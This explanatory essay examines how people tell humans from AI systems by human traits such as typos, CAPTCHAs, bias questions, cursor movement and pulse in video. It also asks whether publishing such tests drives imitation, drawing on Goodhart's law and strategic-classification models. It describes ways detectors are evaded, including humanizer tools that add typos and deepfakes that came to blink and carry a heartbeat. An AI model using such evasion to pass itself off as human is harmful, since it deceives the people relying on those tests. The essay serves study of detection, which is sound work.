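# Detecting AI by human traits, and the incentive to build AI that imitates people

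## What it means to detect AI by human traits

Websites, survey researchers, teachers and people reading email sometimes need to know whether they are dealing with a person or an AI system. Many of their methods rely on traits typical of people, such as being able to read distorted letters, writing without stock phrases or making certain mistakes. A human-trait test is any formal or informal procedure that uses such traits to classify something as human or AI. Its criterion is the trait or set of traits it measures.

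Once people know which human trait a test looks for, anyone who gains by passing the test has a reason to make a machine show that trait. It is an open question whether this incentive leads developers to build AI that imitates people. Machines might come to resemble people without that incentive, or only in the one respect that the test measures.

Spelling mistakes in email are an everyday example of a human trait used to detect AI. In April 2026 Ben Horwitz, a business student and venture investor, released Sinceerly, a browser extension that adds typos, slang and abbreviations to AI-written emails. Tangermann, in *New Browser Plugin Adds Typos to Your AI-Generated Emails*, traces the idea to bosses and teachers who had grown suspicious of any text that looked too tidy. Horwitz meant the tool as satire, according to Fast Company's *This ‘anti-Grammarly’ AI tool adds typos to your emails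 on purpose*, though he charges $4.99 a month for it after a short free trial. He used it to email the chief executives of five Fortune 500 companies, and four replied. With only five emails and no unaltered ones for comparison, this test can't show whether the typos made a difference.

Treating typos as a sign of a human writer is new. Nicole Ellison, who studies human-computer interaction at the University of Michigan, found in earlier research that people read typos, for instance in online dating, as a sign of poor education or indifference. Hindi (2026) reports in *Does a typo prove you’re human?* that she now thinks a typo may signal that the writer cared enough to write the message personally. A typo can signal this only as long as AI systems seldom make them.

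### What the tests measure

Five kinds of trait cover most of the tests in use. The most familiar is an ability that machines lack. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites place in front of a login or sign-up page, began with distorted text because programs could not read it. That ability no longer separates people from the best machines. Song, Su and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models in *HLL* (2026), and four transcribed every text puzzle correctly. Designers have turned to other abilities. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), Liu, Luo and colleagues built 27 families of interactive puzzles, including some where the information needed to solve the puzzle appears only over several steps. People solved nearly all of them, while AI agents (systems that operate a browser on their own) succeeded in fewer than one attempt in ten.

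A test can also rely on a weakness that people have and machines lack. Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026), in *Just Be Human*, took eleven questions from research on cognitive biases, the regular errors in human judgment. One question asks which of two hospitals, with about 45 and about 15 births a day, records more days when over 60% of the babies are boys. The right answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples vary more, but many people get it wrong. The researchers trained a standard classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into groups, on the answers of 914 people and on 2,574 sets of answers from AI systems. The classifier compares the whole pattern of answers with the patterns typical of each group, rather than marking each answer right or wrong, so it can detect a machine that is too correct or that errs in ways people do not.

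Most people who judge by writing style use no software. In May 2026, social media users accused Nike of using AI because a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner contained an em dash (Drucker, 2026, *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?*). Readers who use this kind of test look for a sign of AI and infer a human author if they don't find one. Many people use em dashes, so one dash in a post is very weak evidence of who wrote it.

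Other tests record how someone moves a mouse or types. The detector in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) uses features such as the straightness of the cursor's path, the length of clicks, and jumps in which the pointer reaches a target without crossing the space between. These are process features, which measure how someone did a task rather than what answer they gave. They are easy to confuse with features of the task. The human recordings in that study came from people solving CAPTCHAs with only a mouse, so a detector could have learned simply to label anyone who types as a machine. When the researchers removed every feature tied to the task, the detector's overall score fell by only about 1%, which suggests that mouse movements did help distinguish people from AI agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) shows that such records can even distinguish between AI agents whose network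 connections look alike.

Finally, a detector can look for bodily signs, such as the slight change in skin colour with each heartbeat, which a camera can pick up. Deepfakes are videos in which software has altered or replaced a face. *DeepRhythm* (2020) introduced a deepfake detector based on the conjecture that this manipulation disrupts or entirely breaks the rhythm of the colour changes.

A single test may combine several of these traits. For example, some puzzles in the benchmark by Song and colleagues accept a correct answer only if it comes with a plausible record of clicks and drags.

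### How often a test is wrong

Suppose a test scores texts from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more AI-like, and flags anything above 5. Four AI texts score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and four human texts score 7, 4, 2 and 1. The test flags three of the four AI texts, so its true positive rate, the share of AI texts it flags, is 75%. It also flags one of the four human texts, so its false positive rate, the share of human texts it flags, is 25%. Raising the cut-off to 7.5 would reduce the false positive rate to zero, but the test would then miss the AI text that scored 6, and its true positive rate would drop to 50%.

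Both rates depend on the cut-off, so researchers often report a measure that doesn't need one, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen AI case as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human case. The eight texts make 16 pairs of one AI text and one human text. The AI texts that scored 9 and 8 outrank all four human texts, the one that scored 6 outranks three, and the one that scored 3 outranks two. The AI text therefore ranks higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

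The share of accusations that are false also depends on how common AI texts are, so none of these figures measures it. If a teacher ran the same test, with its cut-off at 5, on 900 human essays and 100 AI ones, it would flag 225 of the human essays and 75 of the AI ones, so three out of four accused students would be innocent.

Unaided readers can do worse than that imaginary test. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave students transcripts of Turing tests, conversations in which a judge tries to work out whether an unseen partner is a machine. The students identified the most convincing version of GPT-4 as AI only 22% of the time and mistook real people for AI in about 42% of cases, which is less accurate than guessing at random. The original judges, who could choose their own questions, were right more often overall (64.8% against 48.6%).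 But they came from a different population, so the gap may not be due to the questioning alone.

Automated tests look much stronger in published results. A classifier using the bias questions of Dgani and colleagues had an average AUC of 0.993 on AI systems that were not in its training data; when set to recognise 95% of one group, it mislabelled 1.3% of the other. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested process features by giving people and AI agents 30 short psychological tasks. On the 13 tasks where both did equally well, a classifier given only the results had an AUC of 0.55, barely above guessing, while one given data on how the participants had worked reached 0.88.

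A high AUC on one collection of cases, however, may not carry over to another. *Pulse or Provenance?* (Harraq and Aldwairi, 2026) examined pulse-reading detectors. On one set of videos, in which software had animated a still picture of a face, a simple measure of colour change reached an AUC of 0.998. But when detectors of this kind were moved to a different collection, they labelled over 99% of the real videos as fake.

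The detectors were not measuring a pulse either. Colour changes in the background worked as well as those in the face, and a more refined pulse-reading program did worse, at 0.87. When the researchers added an artificial pulse to the fakes, the detectors accepted 2.5% of them as real, against 2.0% before. A test can measure something other than what its designers intended, and this affects the incentive to imitate people, since giving a fake face a heartbeat would have gained its maker almost nothing here.

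### Who sets the test, and who wants to pass it

The email case involves four parties. The recipient sets the test by trusting messages with typos more than polished ones. The sender is the user who wants to pass it. Horwitz is a toolmaker, someone who builds software or instructions around models that others trained. His product is a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text so that it reads, or scores, as human. Anthropic and OpenAI are developers, organisations that train AI models. They were involved indirectly, because Horwitz used Claude and ChatGPT to write the extension. Nothing in the story suggests that either company wanted its models to misspell words.

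People who ask whether tests push "developers" towards imitation may have any of the last three in mind, and the answer differs for each.

A user can respond to a detection test with almost no effort. In a radio story carried by WEKU (2025), graduate student Daniel Zock describes asking ChatGPT to avoid em dashes, and says that people he knows ask their AI assistants for less perfect prose to seem more human. The maker of a humanizer tool needs only enough customers who want this, and can sell to them without changing the underlying model. Responding is harder for a developer, because a trait trained into a general model reaches everyone who uses it, and most people who ask for help with an email want the spelling right. Many humanizers on the market would therefore be evidence that users and toolmakers respond to a test, but not that developers do.

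Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, makes this distinction less clear. It changes the model itself, as a developer's work does, but a small team can fine-tune a model that someone else has released.

People who don't use AI also respond to the tests. *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (Pal, 2026) reports that AI detectors are leading writers to rethink their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation. *Contrariwise* (Hollandbeck, 2026) describes people who insert typos to prove that a person wrote the text. Peter Sleiman, the creative director of a video agency, told Veltman (2025) that he sometimes makes small typos on purpose when he wants to seem human. A criterion can therefore shift both because machines acquire the trait and because people begin to produce it deliberately. A typo may now reflect the writer's guess about what the reader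 suspects rather than haste.

### Three ways a trait stops distinguishing

Mimicry means that a machine shows a human trait, whether or not anyone intended it to. This can happen in three ways, only one of which involves the incentive to pass a test.

Someone may optimise against the test. Sinceerly is a crude example, since its typos serve only to make a reader think of a person. Rmus and colleagues expect the same of subtler traits. They argue that because detection is a contest, any behavioural feature that a detector uses may become a target for optimisation.

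Someone may want the trait for a different reason, such as to study how people think. Researchers made Centaur for this purpose by fine-tuning a language model on more than ten million human choices from over 160 psychological experiments. Rmus and colleagues ran Centaur on three of their tasks. Their classifier, which had not been trained on Centaur, labeled 44% of its runs as human, compared with at most 20% for the leading commercial agents.

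AI may also acquire a human trait as a by-product of general progress. The models that transcribed every text CAPTCHA in Song and colleagues' study were general systems, and reading odd lettering is part of reading images. Harraq and Aldwairi note that a face-swap video can inherit a valid heartbeat from the footage of the real person underneath, so the forger may reproduce the trait without having thought about it.

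These routes are hard to tell apart from the outside, because in each case a test that used to work stops working. A user who bans em dashes may want to fool a reader, may just dislike em dashes, or both. Showing that the incentive played a part would take further evidence, such as that the trait appeared soon after the criterion became public, that the measured feature changed while related ones did not, or that somebody paid for the change. The cause also matters in practice, because keeping a criterion secret may slow down people who are optimising against it but does nothing about a trait that developers want anyway or that comes with better models.

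There are four positions on detecting AI by human traits. The first is that publishing a test encourages developers to build AI that imitates the traits it checks, which makes the test unreliable. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop measuring what it was chosen for once it becomes a target. The second is that models grow humanlike mainly because of how developers train them and what customers like, and would do so even if nobody tested for human traits. The third is that the pressure to pass tests is useful, because a machine has to acquire a real ability to beat a well-chosen test, as happened with CAPTCHAs. The fourth is that human traits are the wrong thing to check, and that people should instead prove their identity, or developers should mark the origin of what their models produce.

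## The case that a published test becomes a target

Horwitz built Sinceerly because some readers had begun to distrust tidy prose. People who think that publishing a test turns its criterion into a target expect the same to happen to any human trait, provided that four premises are true:

1. The people who want an AI's work to pass know the criterion or can work it out.
2. They gain something if it passes.
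3. A machine can show the trait without being human.
4. Copying the trait costs them less than passing is worth.

If all four hold, these people will copy the trait. More AI cases will then show it, making it weaker evidence that a case is human. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a paper on AI in scholarly publishing, applies this reasoning to programs that detect AI-written text. These programs rely on statistical patterns. Once their results affect screening or enforcement, people who use AI to write have an incentive to reduce or remove those patterns. According to the paper, a defence makes AI harder to use but doesn't necessarily remove the reason for using it.

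Each premise can fail, with different consequences. Outsiders can't aim at a criterion they don't know, so a secret test lasts at least until someone finds out what it measures, which may not take long. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification*, the paper behind the standard mathematical model of this problem, that information about a classifier may leak and that outsiders can often learn it from the classifier's decisions.

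If passing the test brings no gain, the trait stays informative even when everyone knows about it. A historian who runs a detector over old essays can publish the method with little risk, because the writers can no longer revise them. Publishing a test also creates an incentive to copy the trait only if those who could copy it would benefit. A reply to a cold email benefits the sender, but it benefits OpenAI only if senders choose their AI system partly because its emails get replies.

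Publishing a test would be harmless if no machine could show the trait it checks for. Such traits are hard to find online, because the tester sees only data, and any program that can produce the same data can show the trait. For example, a typo is a character in a string, and a pulse on video is a slight change in the colour of some pixels.

Finally, people who know about the trait and could copy it will still leave it alone if passing the test isn't worth the effort and expense. That depends on where the test is used. The same puzzle might keep programs out of a blog's comment section but not out of a concert ticket sale.

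Even if all four premises are true, they support only the prediction that a machine will imitate the trait the test measures, not that it will become humanlike in other respects.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The British economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, about measures that become targets, comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities.

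Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four causes of such a collapse. In their terms, a goal is what someone wants, and a proxy is what that person measures instead. In a human-trait test, the goal is to tell people from AI systems, and the proxy is the criterion.

Some of the damage happens even when no one is trying to pass the test. Every proxy is imperfect, so a score reflects the goal plus some error, and selecting the highest scores also selects for large errors. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Likewise, a website that admitted only the accounts with the most humanlike mouse movements would let in some AI agents that scored well by chance.

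How much this matters depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect is very weak if the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). But if extreme errors are common enough, then among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. A detector with rare but enormous errors could therefore give its most human scores to machines.

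In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works within the usual range but fails outside it. One or two typos in an email may suggest a human writer, but forty suggest a faulty program or a person making a joke. A reader who always trusted the email with more typos would end up trusting emails unlike any the rule was based on.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy but the goal doesn't change with it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies training a language model against an automatic scorer, gives an example. If informative answers tend to be long and the scorer learns to reward length, training produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, people make typos when they type in a hurry, but adding typos to a finished text doesn't mean a person wrote it.

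Manheim and Garrabrant use the causal label only for cases in which the party relying on the proxy causes its collapse. A school could do this by advising honest students to leave a few small errors in their essays so that teachers wouldn't suspect them. The errors would soon mainly show which students had read the advice.

Manheim and Garrabrant call it adversarial Goodhart when someone with other goals causes the collapse. They describe two main versions. In one, the other party already had its own goals, like a spammer who wanted accounts long before any website tested for humans. In the other, the tester creates the motive by offering a reward. They call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. A teacher who trusts essays more if they contain mistakes is offering this kind of reward.

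*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online response to an earlier version of the classification, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional form doesn't resemble what Goodhart was describing. The complaint about breadth has some force here, because the label covers both a student using a humanizer and a criminal running thousands of fake accounts, whose costs and gains have little in common.

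The regressional and extremal forms matter less to the case against publishing a test, because both would also occur with a secret test. A tester can also estimate ordinary errors in advance from a sample of human and AI cases. The adversarial form explains who changes the trait and why. The causal form explains why the change succeeds. The trait was a by-product of being human, so someone can add it to a machine's work without changing who or what did the work. A sample taken before publication can't reveal this damage, because publication prompts the behaviour that causes it.

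### Why a machine cannot pass honestly

With many other tests, some people who change their behaviour to meet the criterion also gain the quality being tested. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that favours job applicants with many open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better programmers, the company's rule leads to improvement, because applicants who contribute more become more skilled as well as more likely to be favoured. If skilled programmers merely tend to contribute more, the rule leads to gaming, because applicants can gain the company's favour without becoming better programmers.

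A lender or a university can hope that some applicants who adapt to its criteria will actually improve. A machine that adapts to a human-trait test is always gaming it in this sense, because adapting cannot make the machine a person. The machine may gain a real ability, such as reading distorted letters, but it is still the kind of test-taker the test is meant to detect.

The sender of an email, by contrast, can make the message human by writing it themselves. Miller and colleagues show that a rule can encourage improvement even if it uses only features that don't influence what it is meant to predict, when changing the underlying cause is easy enough compared with faking its effects. Before humanizers existed, the easiest way to send an email that read as if a person had written it may well have been to write it yourself. A cheap humanizer removes that advantage by making the signs of human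 writing easy to add.

### How copying weakens the evidence

The damage depends on how many AIs come to show the trait. Suppose 90% of people and 5% of AIs show it, and 80% of all cases are human. Out of 1,000 cases, 720 of the 800 people have the trait, and so do 10 of the 200 AIs. A case with the trait therefore has a 720 in 730 chance of being human, or 98.6%.

Now suppose AIs copy the trait until 60% of them show it. Then 720 people and 120 AIs have it, and the probability falls to 720 in 840, or 85.7%. If 95% of AIs show it, the probability is 720 in 910, or 79.1%, which is below the 80% the tester could have assumed without checking for the trait. AIs now show the trait more often than people do, so it is weak evidence that something is an AI.

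| AIs that show the trait | Chance that a case with the trait is human | Chance that a case without the trait is human |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.6% | 29.6% |
| 60% | 85.7% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 95% | 79.1% | 88.9% |

The test gets worse gradually as more AIs copy the trait. Even when most AIs do, the trait still gives the tester some information, and it becomes worthless only when AIs show it exactly as often as people do. The test's AUC falls from 0.925 to 0.65 when 60% of AIs show the trait, and to 0.475, slightly worse than guessing, when 95% do.

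People who lack the trait are worse off well before that point. Every row of the table includes 80 of them. If the tester flags every case without the trait, all 80 are flagged, along with 190 AIs at first, then 80, and finally 10. The share of flagged cases that are human rises from 30% to 50% to 89%. A tester who monitored only the false positive rate would miss this, because the people's behaviour hasn't changed and the rate stays at 10%.

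### The game between tester and subject

These figures rest on an assumed amount of copying. Hardt and colleagues instead derive the amount from costs and gains. Their model founded the field of strategic classification, which studies classifiers whose subjects can change their features, at a cost, to get the label they want. Their opening example is university admissions. Studies have found that children from homes with many books do better at school, so a university might want to use the number of books at home to choose students. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could buy many that they never read.

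The game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects cases. Contestant sees the rule and can change a case's features before Jury applies it, at a cost that both players know. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant changes a case that would be rejected only if getting it accepted costs less than 2. Formally, Contestant changes features *x* to the *y* that maximizes *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*), where *f* is the rule and *c* is the cost of the change. Jury's payoff is the share of cases in which the verdict on the altered features matches the truth about the original case. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it.

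To see how the game works for a human-trait test, suppose a detector gives scores up to 100, with higher scores meaning more humanlike. AIs' scores are spread evenly from 20 to 60, and people's from 60 to 100. A pass mark of 60 separates the two groups perfectly.

The tester then publishes the rule. Passing is worth 10 to whoever runs an AI, and each extra point costs 0.5, so buying up to 20 points is worthwhile. An AI at 45 needs 15 points, which cost 7.5 and leave a profit of 2.5. An AI at 35 would need 25 points at a cost of 12.5, so its operator doesn't buy them. The half of the AIs that started above 40 now pass. If 800 of 1,000 cases are human, as before, 100 AIs pass along with the 800 people, and the share of humans among those who pass drops from 100% to 88.9%. The tester can raise the pass mark, but some people will then have to buy extra points too.

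If a point costs 0.1, no pass mark keeps any AI out, because even the AI that starts at 20 can reach 100 by spending 8, which is less than the 10 it gains by passing. The best the tester can do is accept everybody, which is right in 80% of cases only because 80% of cases are human. The result depends on the ratio between the value of passing and the price of a point, so the test would also fail if the price stayed at 0.5 and the value of passing rose from 10 to 50.

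People who game a test may lose something other than money by doing so. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short user comments from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. Half the comments were spam. They scored each of 15 features by how much a spammer would lose by changing it. Changing the number of words or capital letters scored 0.1, while removing web links or phone numbers scored 1, since a spam message without its link may be pointless. They then simulated spammers who altered their messages to get past the classifier. A classifier that took these losses into account did better than a standard one, even when the spammers made only small changes and even when the researchers had got the scores partly wrong. Adding a few typos to an AI-written email is like changing the capital letters in this experiment, because the email still serves its purpose.

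The model doesn't imply that every published test fails. Hardt and colleagues prove that a tester can efficiently find a near-optimal rule for an important class of costs, in which the cost of a move depends only on the difference between what the new features cost and what the old ones were worth, as with the price of 50 additional books. For costs in general, finding even a near-optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Even the best possible rule can perform poorly, as in the example at 0.1 a point.

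### What the game assumes about the players

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) reviews the research that followed. Most of it assumes that subjects know the rule, that the tester knows how burdensome changes are for them, that they choose the response with the greatest net benefit to them, and that all of them can respond. Much of it also assumes that changing a case's features does not change its true label. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) identifies this as the key causal assumption behind gaming. It fits machines facing a human-trait test unusually well, but the other assumptions are more doubtful.

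Podimata notes that people seldom have full information about the rules that others apply to them. They may not need it to raise their scores. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring, loans and law school admissions. The simulated people asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 how to divide their effort among the features they could change. The models were not given the scoring rule, but their advice raised scores on average about as much as the theory predicts for people who know the rule, and sometimes more. This suggests that keeping a rule unpublished may offer little protection when its content is easy to guess. Anyone can guess that lenders prefer a high income, but far fewer people would guess that a detector measures how straight a cursor moves.

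People can also respond badly to a rule they know. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, gave 100 participants a budget of ten hours to improve a college application. A chart showed them exactly how much each part counted. With two parts of similar weight, 21 of 27 people found the best way to divide the time. With four parts of unequal weight, only 1 of 24 did, and that group spent, on average, about four hours too few on the part that counted most.

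Ebrahimi and colleagues show that such mistakes can make the tester worse off, because people who deserve to pass also misjudge what they need to do. In a human-trait test, a student with a naturally formal style might try to sound more human and change the wrong things.

A tester who expects too much gaming does damage as well. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models subjects who feel losses more strongly than gains, judge their chances from a rough sense of where they stand, and overrate small probabilities. Some of these subjects give up when copying would have benefited them. A tester who has tightened the rule against them then rejects honest cases needlessly, which the researchers call over-defense. Other subjects change more than they need to and get past a rule designed for smaller changes. The researchers call this under-defense.

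In simulations on a standard data set for predicting income, each classifier did better with the kind of subject it was designed for. A classifier designed for rational subjects was right 78.5% of the time with them and 72.4% with biased ones. A classifier designed for biased subjects was right 81.5% of the time with them and 75.3% with rational ones. A tester would therefore have to know which kind to expect. The simulated biases came from the same branch of psychology as the second classifier's design, which probably makes the result look stronger than it is.

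Toolmakers probably resemble the calculating Contestant of the original game more than loan applicants do. They can try many versions of a tool against a public detector and keep whichever scores best. They also lower the cost of changing. In the basic game each subject bears the cost of its own changes, but a toolmaker has to work out only once how to copy a trait and can then sell the result to thousands of customers for very little. In the numerical example, a good humanizer lowers the cost of a point from 0.5 towards 0.1.

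A developer has different incentives, because most of the value of passing the test goes to the user, while a change to a general model affects every customer. In the game, a developer will therefore copy a trait only if enough customers want it or if the trait is worth having for some other reason.

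## The case that models grow humanlike for other reasons

Some people think today's models would be about as humanlike even if nobody had ever published a detector or a list of telltale phrases. They attribute the resemblance to developers, who train models on human writing, sell them to customers who like a human manner, and keep removing flaws that happened to make machines recognizable. People with this view can still accept that humanizers exist and that some users want them.

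### Training on what people wrote

A language model first learns by predicting text. It gives each possible next word a probability, and training adjusts the model to make the word the writer actually used more likely. Training minimises the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to that word. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people use each word in that context. If writers misspell "definitely" one time in twenty, a model that achieves this minimum gives the misspelling a 5% chance. If it then samples words with those probabilities, it makes the mistake as often as people do.

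Models learn human habits, including errors, from their training data. A model that predicted perfectly would write text with the same statistics as that data, and no test of the text alone could distinguish them, even though nobody had designed the model to pass such a test.

*How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups held in October and November 2023 with 30 American technology workers. One designer called the human feel of AI text "an inherent byproduct" of training on human writing. A content manager had seen ChatGPT make comma errors that are common among people, and wondered if it had learned them from its training text.

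Image generators complicate the argument because many of them are trained to pass a test. In a generative adversarial network, one program produces images, another classifies them as real or generated, and the first is adjusted until the second fails. Communications of the ACM's *Outsmarting Deepfake Video* notes that the inventors compared this to a game between counterfeiters and police. The training creates pressure to pass even without a published test. But the built-in test covers only what the training images contain, so if none of the portraits has closed eyes, training doesn't penalise a face that never blinks.

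### What customers pay for

Companies also make products humanlike because users respond well to them. One worker told Díaz and colleagues that people get more comfortable with AI systems as the systems become more human and relatable. A product manager thought humanlike interaction, such as with a virtual-reality avatar, made users feel more connected to the product. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that humanlike language in chatbots can increase customers' emotional connection and their intention to buy, although a product that seems more human than its abilities justify can disappoint people or seem eerie.

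These interviews are weak evidence about what developers do. Only four of the 30 workers had helped train models, and confidentiality agreements kept the interviews from covering particular product decisions. The workers' comments show which reasons seem natural to people in the industry, but not why any company trained a model as it did.

The products companies have released are better evidence. *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* (Peter, West and Riemer, 2025) points out that OpenAI lets users give ChatGPT a personality, that ChatGPT has become chattier and often asks follow-up questions, and that it has a voice mode. Millions of people use AI companion apps every day, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said he would like "AI friends" to make up for missing human contact. A company selling an AI companion gains from its human manner even if every customer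 knows it is a machine and it has no test to pass.

However, customers want only some human traits. They want warmth and easy conversation, but few care whether an agent moves a cursor in a straight line. Some of what they like, such as a cheerful question at the end of every answer, may even reveal that the writer is a machine.

### Giveaways that were also defects

Many old signs of AI were faults that any customer would want fixed. In an article published by the University at Buffalo (2026), the computer scientist Siwei Lyu describes video generators that handle a person's identity separately from their movement and keep both consistent from frame to frame. Their faces no longer show the flicker, or the warping around the eyes and jaw, that investigators used to look for. Lyu also says that voice cloning, which now needs only a few seconds of audio, has crossed the "indistinguishable threshold".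 *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025) contrasts the blurry, glitchy face swaps of 2019 with the "nearly flawless" ones of 2025.

Flicker exposes fake videos, but it also spoils advertisements, so the makers of video tools had reason to remove it even if no one had been looking for fakes. Similarly, general progress in reading images defeated text CAPTCHAs.

Policy specialists in the focus groups described a similar problem with detecting written fraud. Companies used to tell customers that typos and slow replies were signs of a scammer, but this advice no longer works against scammers who use AI. Developers didn't need to know about the advice to undermine it, because nearly all users want correct spelling, and AI that provides it also helps scammers.

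Newer models can also be better at detecting AI. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports experiments in which more than 3,800 people, as well as AI models, tried to tell human answers from machine ones. GPT-5's answers were more humanlike than GPT-4's, and people found it harder to identify their source. But GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 at identifying the source of answers. GPT-5's answers still differed from human ones, but people had trouble using those differences to tell them apart.

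### Chatbot prose that moved away from human prose

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots don't write more like people at every stage of their development, which suggests that training, demand and progress don't all push in one direction. The researchers replaced the human judge of a Turing test with software. They asked nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, each in the style of a particular user described in the prompt. They then trained a classifier to separate the generated replies from an equal number of real ones, so guessing would be right half the time.

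With this usual kind of prompt, the classifier was at least 85% accurate for every model on every platform. The researchers then tried several ways to make the replies more humanlike. These helped, but the classifier still identified 70–80% of replies correctly.

After the prediction stage, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate as helpful. In this study, the instruction-tuned models were easier to detect than the base models, which had been through only the prediction stage. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was also no more humanlike than smaller ones.

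The later stage of training made the prose easier to detect, which is a problem for both sides. Detectors of AI text have been public for years, and developers who wanted their models to pass them would naturally train for that in the later stage. Developers also use that stage to fit models to what users want, so it should have made the prose more human if users wanted human prose. The most likely explanation is that users want something else. A person who asks for help with a letter wants a clear and polite answer, and most human writing on social media is neither. Toxicity remained one of the best clues to whether a person or a model wrote a reply on X and Reddit, even after the researchers' improvements, and developers have good reason to leave that difference alone.

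The finding has limits. Most of the models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and all are well behind the best systems of late 2026. Only the Llama and Mistral families appeared in both base and instruction-tuned versions, and the two Mistral models came from different releases. Later training may also do more to make a model sound unlike people in short political and social replies than in other kinds of text.

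The study also shows that a model can sound more human without sounding more like a particular person. As the replies became harder to detect, their meaning drifted further from what the real user had written. On Bluesky, the median similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match.

### The missing blinks

Blinking and heartbeats in deepfake videos offer a closer look at why fakes become more humanlike. Researchers proposed that fakes lacked each of these traits, and later fakes turned out to have them.

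*In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, June 2018) proposed detecting fake videos by their lack of blinking. People at rest blink about 17 times a minute. Face-swapping programs of the time learned from still photographs, and published photographs seldom show people with closed eyes, so the programs had few examples to copy. The University at Albany (2018), where all three researchers worked, publicised the method on 20 June. Li, Chang and Lyu warned in the paper that a skilled forger could still produce realistic blinks.

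A year later, Lyu wrote in The Conversation's *Detecting deepfakes by looking closely reveals a way to protect against them* that the latest deepfakes had "adapted". Communications of the ACM also reports that new fakes blinked "not long after" the results came out. Even a crude fake from March 2022 showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, blinking as he seemed to call for surrender. Lyu told the magazine that forgers can fix their models once they know which tricks researchers use.

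There is little evidence that the paper caused the fakes to change, although this looks like a clear case of Goodhart's law. Lyu was well placed to see the change, but neither article identifies anyone who altered a program because of the paper, and neither compares blink rates before and after it. *Detecting 'Deepfake' Videos in the Blink of an Eye*, which Lyu wrote in 2018, names training on video as one way that fakes could come to blink. A toolmaker might well use video simply to get more natural movement.

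The one measurement from the following years shows a partial change. In *Detecting Deepfake Videos* (2020), Pishori, Rollins and colleagues counted blinks in videos from a public detection contest. The fakes averaged 2.2 blinks in ten seconds and the real videos 4.8, so blinking still helped distinguish them two years after the 2018 paper. But the fakes' average works out to one blink every four and a half seconds, well within the range of two to ten seconds that Lyu gives as normal for a healthy adult. A detector that looked for faces that hardly blinked would have passed the average fake. Pishori and colleagues say that blink detection had lost its effectiveness. They attribute this to the rapid improvement of deepfake generators and don't mention any response to the 2018 paper.

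It is also unclear how well checking for blinks detected deepfakes in the first place. Pishori and colleagues credit the original method with 99% accuracy on deepfakes, but the 0.99 in the 2018 paper measures how well it told open eyes from closed ones.

### The inherited heartbeat

Pulse-reading detectors relied on the assumption that making a deepfake destroys the pulse. *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025) tested that assumption. The researchers filmed twelve people, recording the heartbeat of some of them with an electrocardiogram, and made 858 fakes by swapping faces between the videos. They made another 32 with DeepFaceLive, a public face-swapping tool. They then compared the pulse in each fake with the pulse of the person in the driver video, the real footage that supplies the fake's movements.

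The two pulses largely matched. Heart rates read from genuine videos were off by an average of 1.8 beats per minute. Those read from the fakes differed from the driver's true rate by an average of 1.85 beats per minute with one method and 3.24 with the other. The median correlation between the heart rate in a fake and the heart rate in its driver video was 0.55 for the researchers' own fakes and 0.89 for those made with DeepFaceLive.

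Neither method models a pulse, and the team was surprised to find a heartbeat in the fakes. Peter Eisert, who led the work, explains in *Deepfakes now come with a realistic heartbeat, making them harder to unmask* (2025) that slight variations in the real person's skin tone pass into the fake along with the facial movements.

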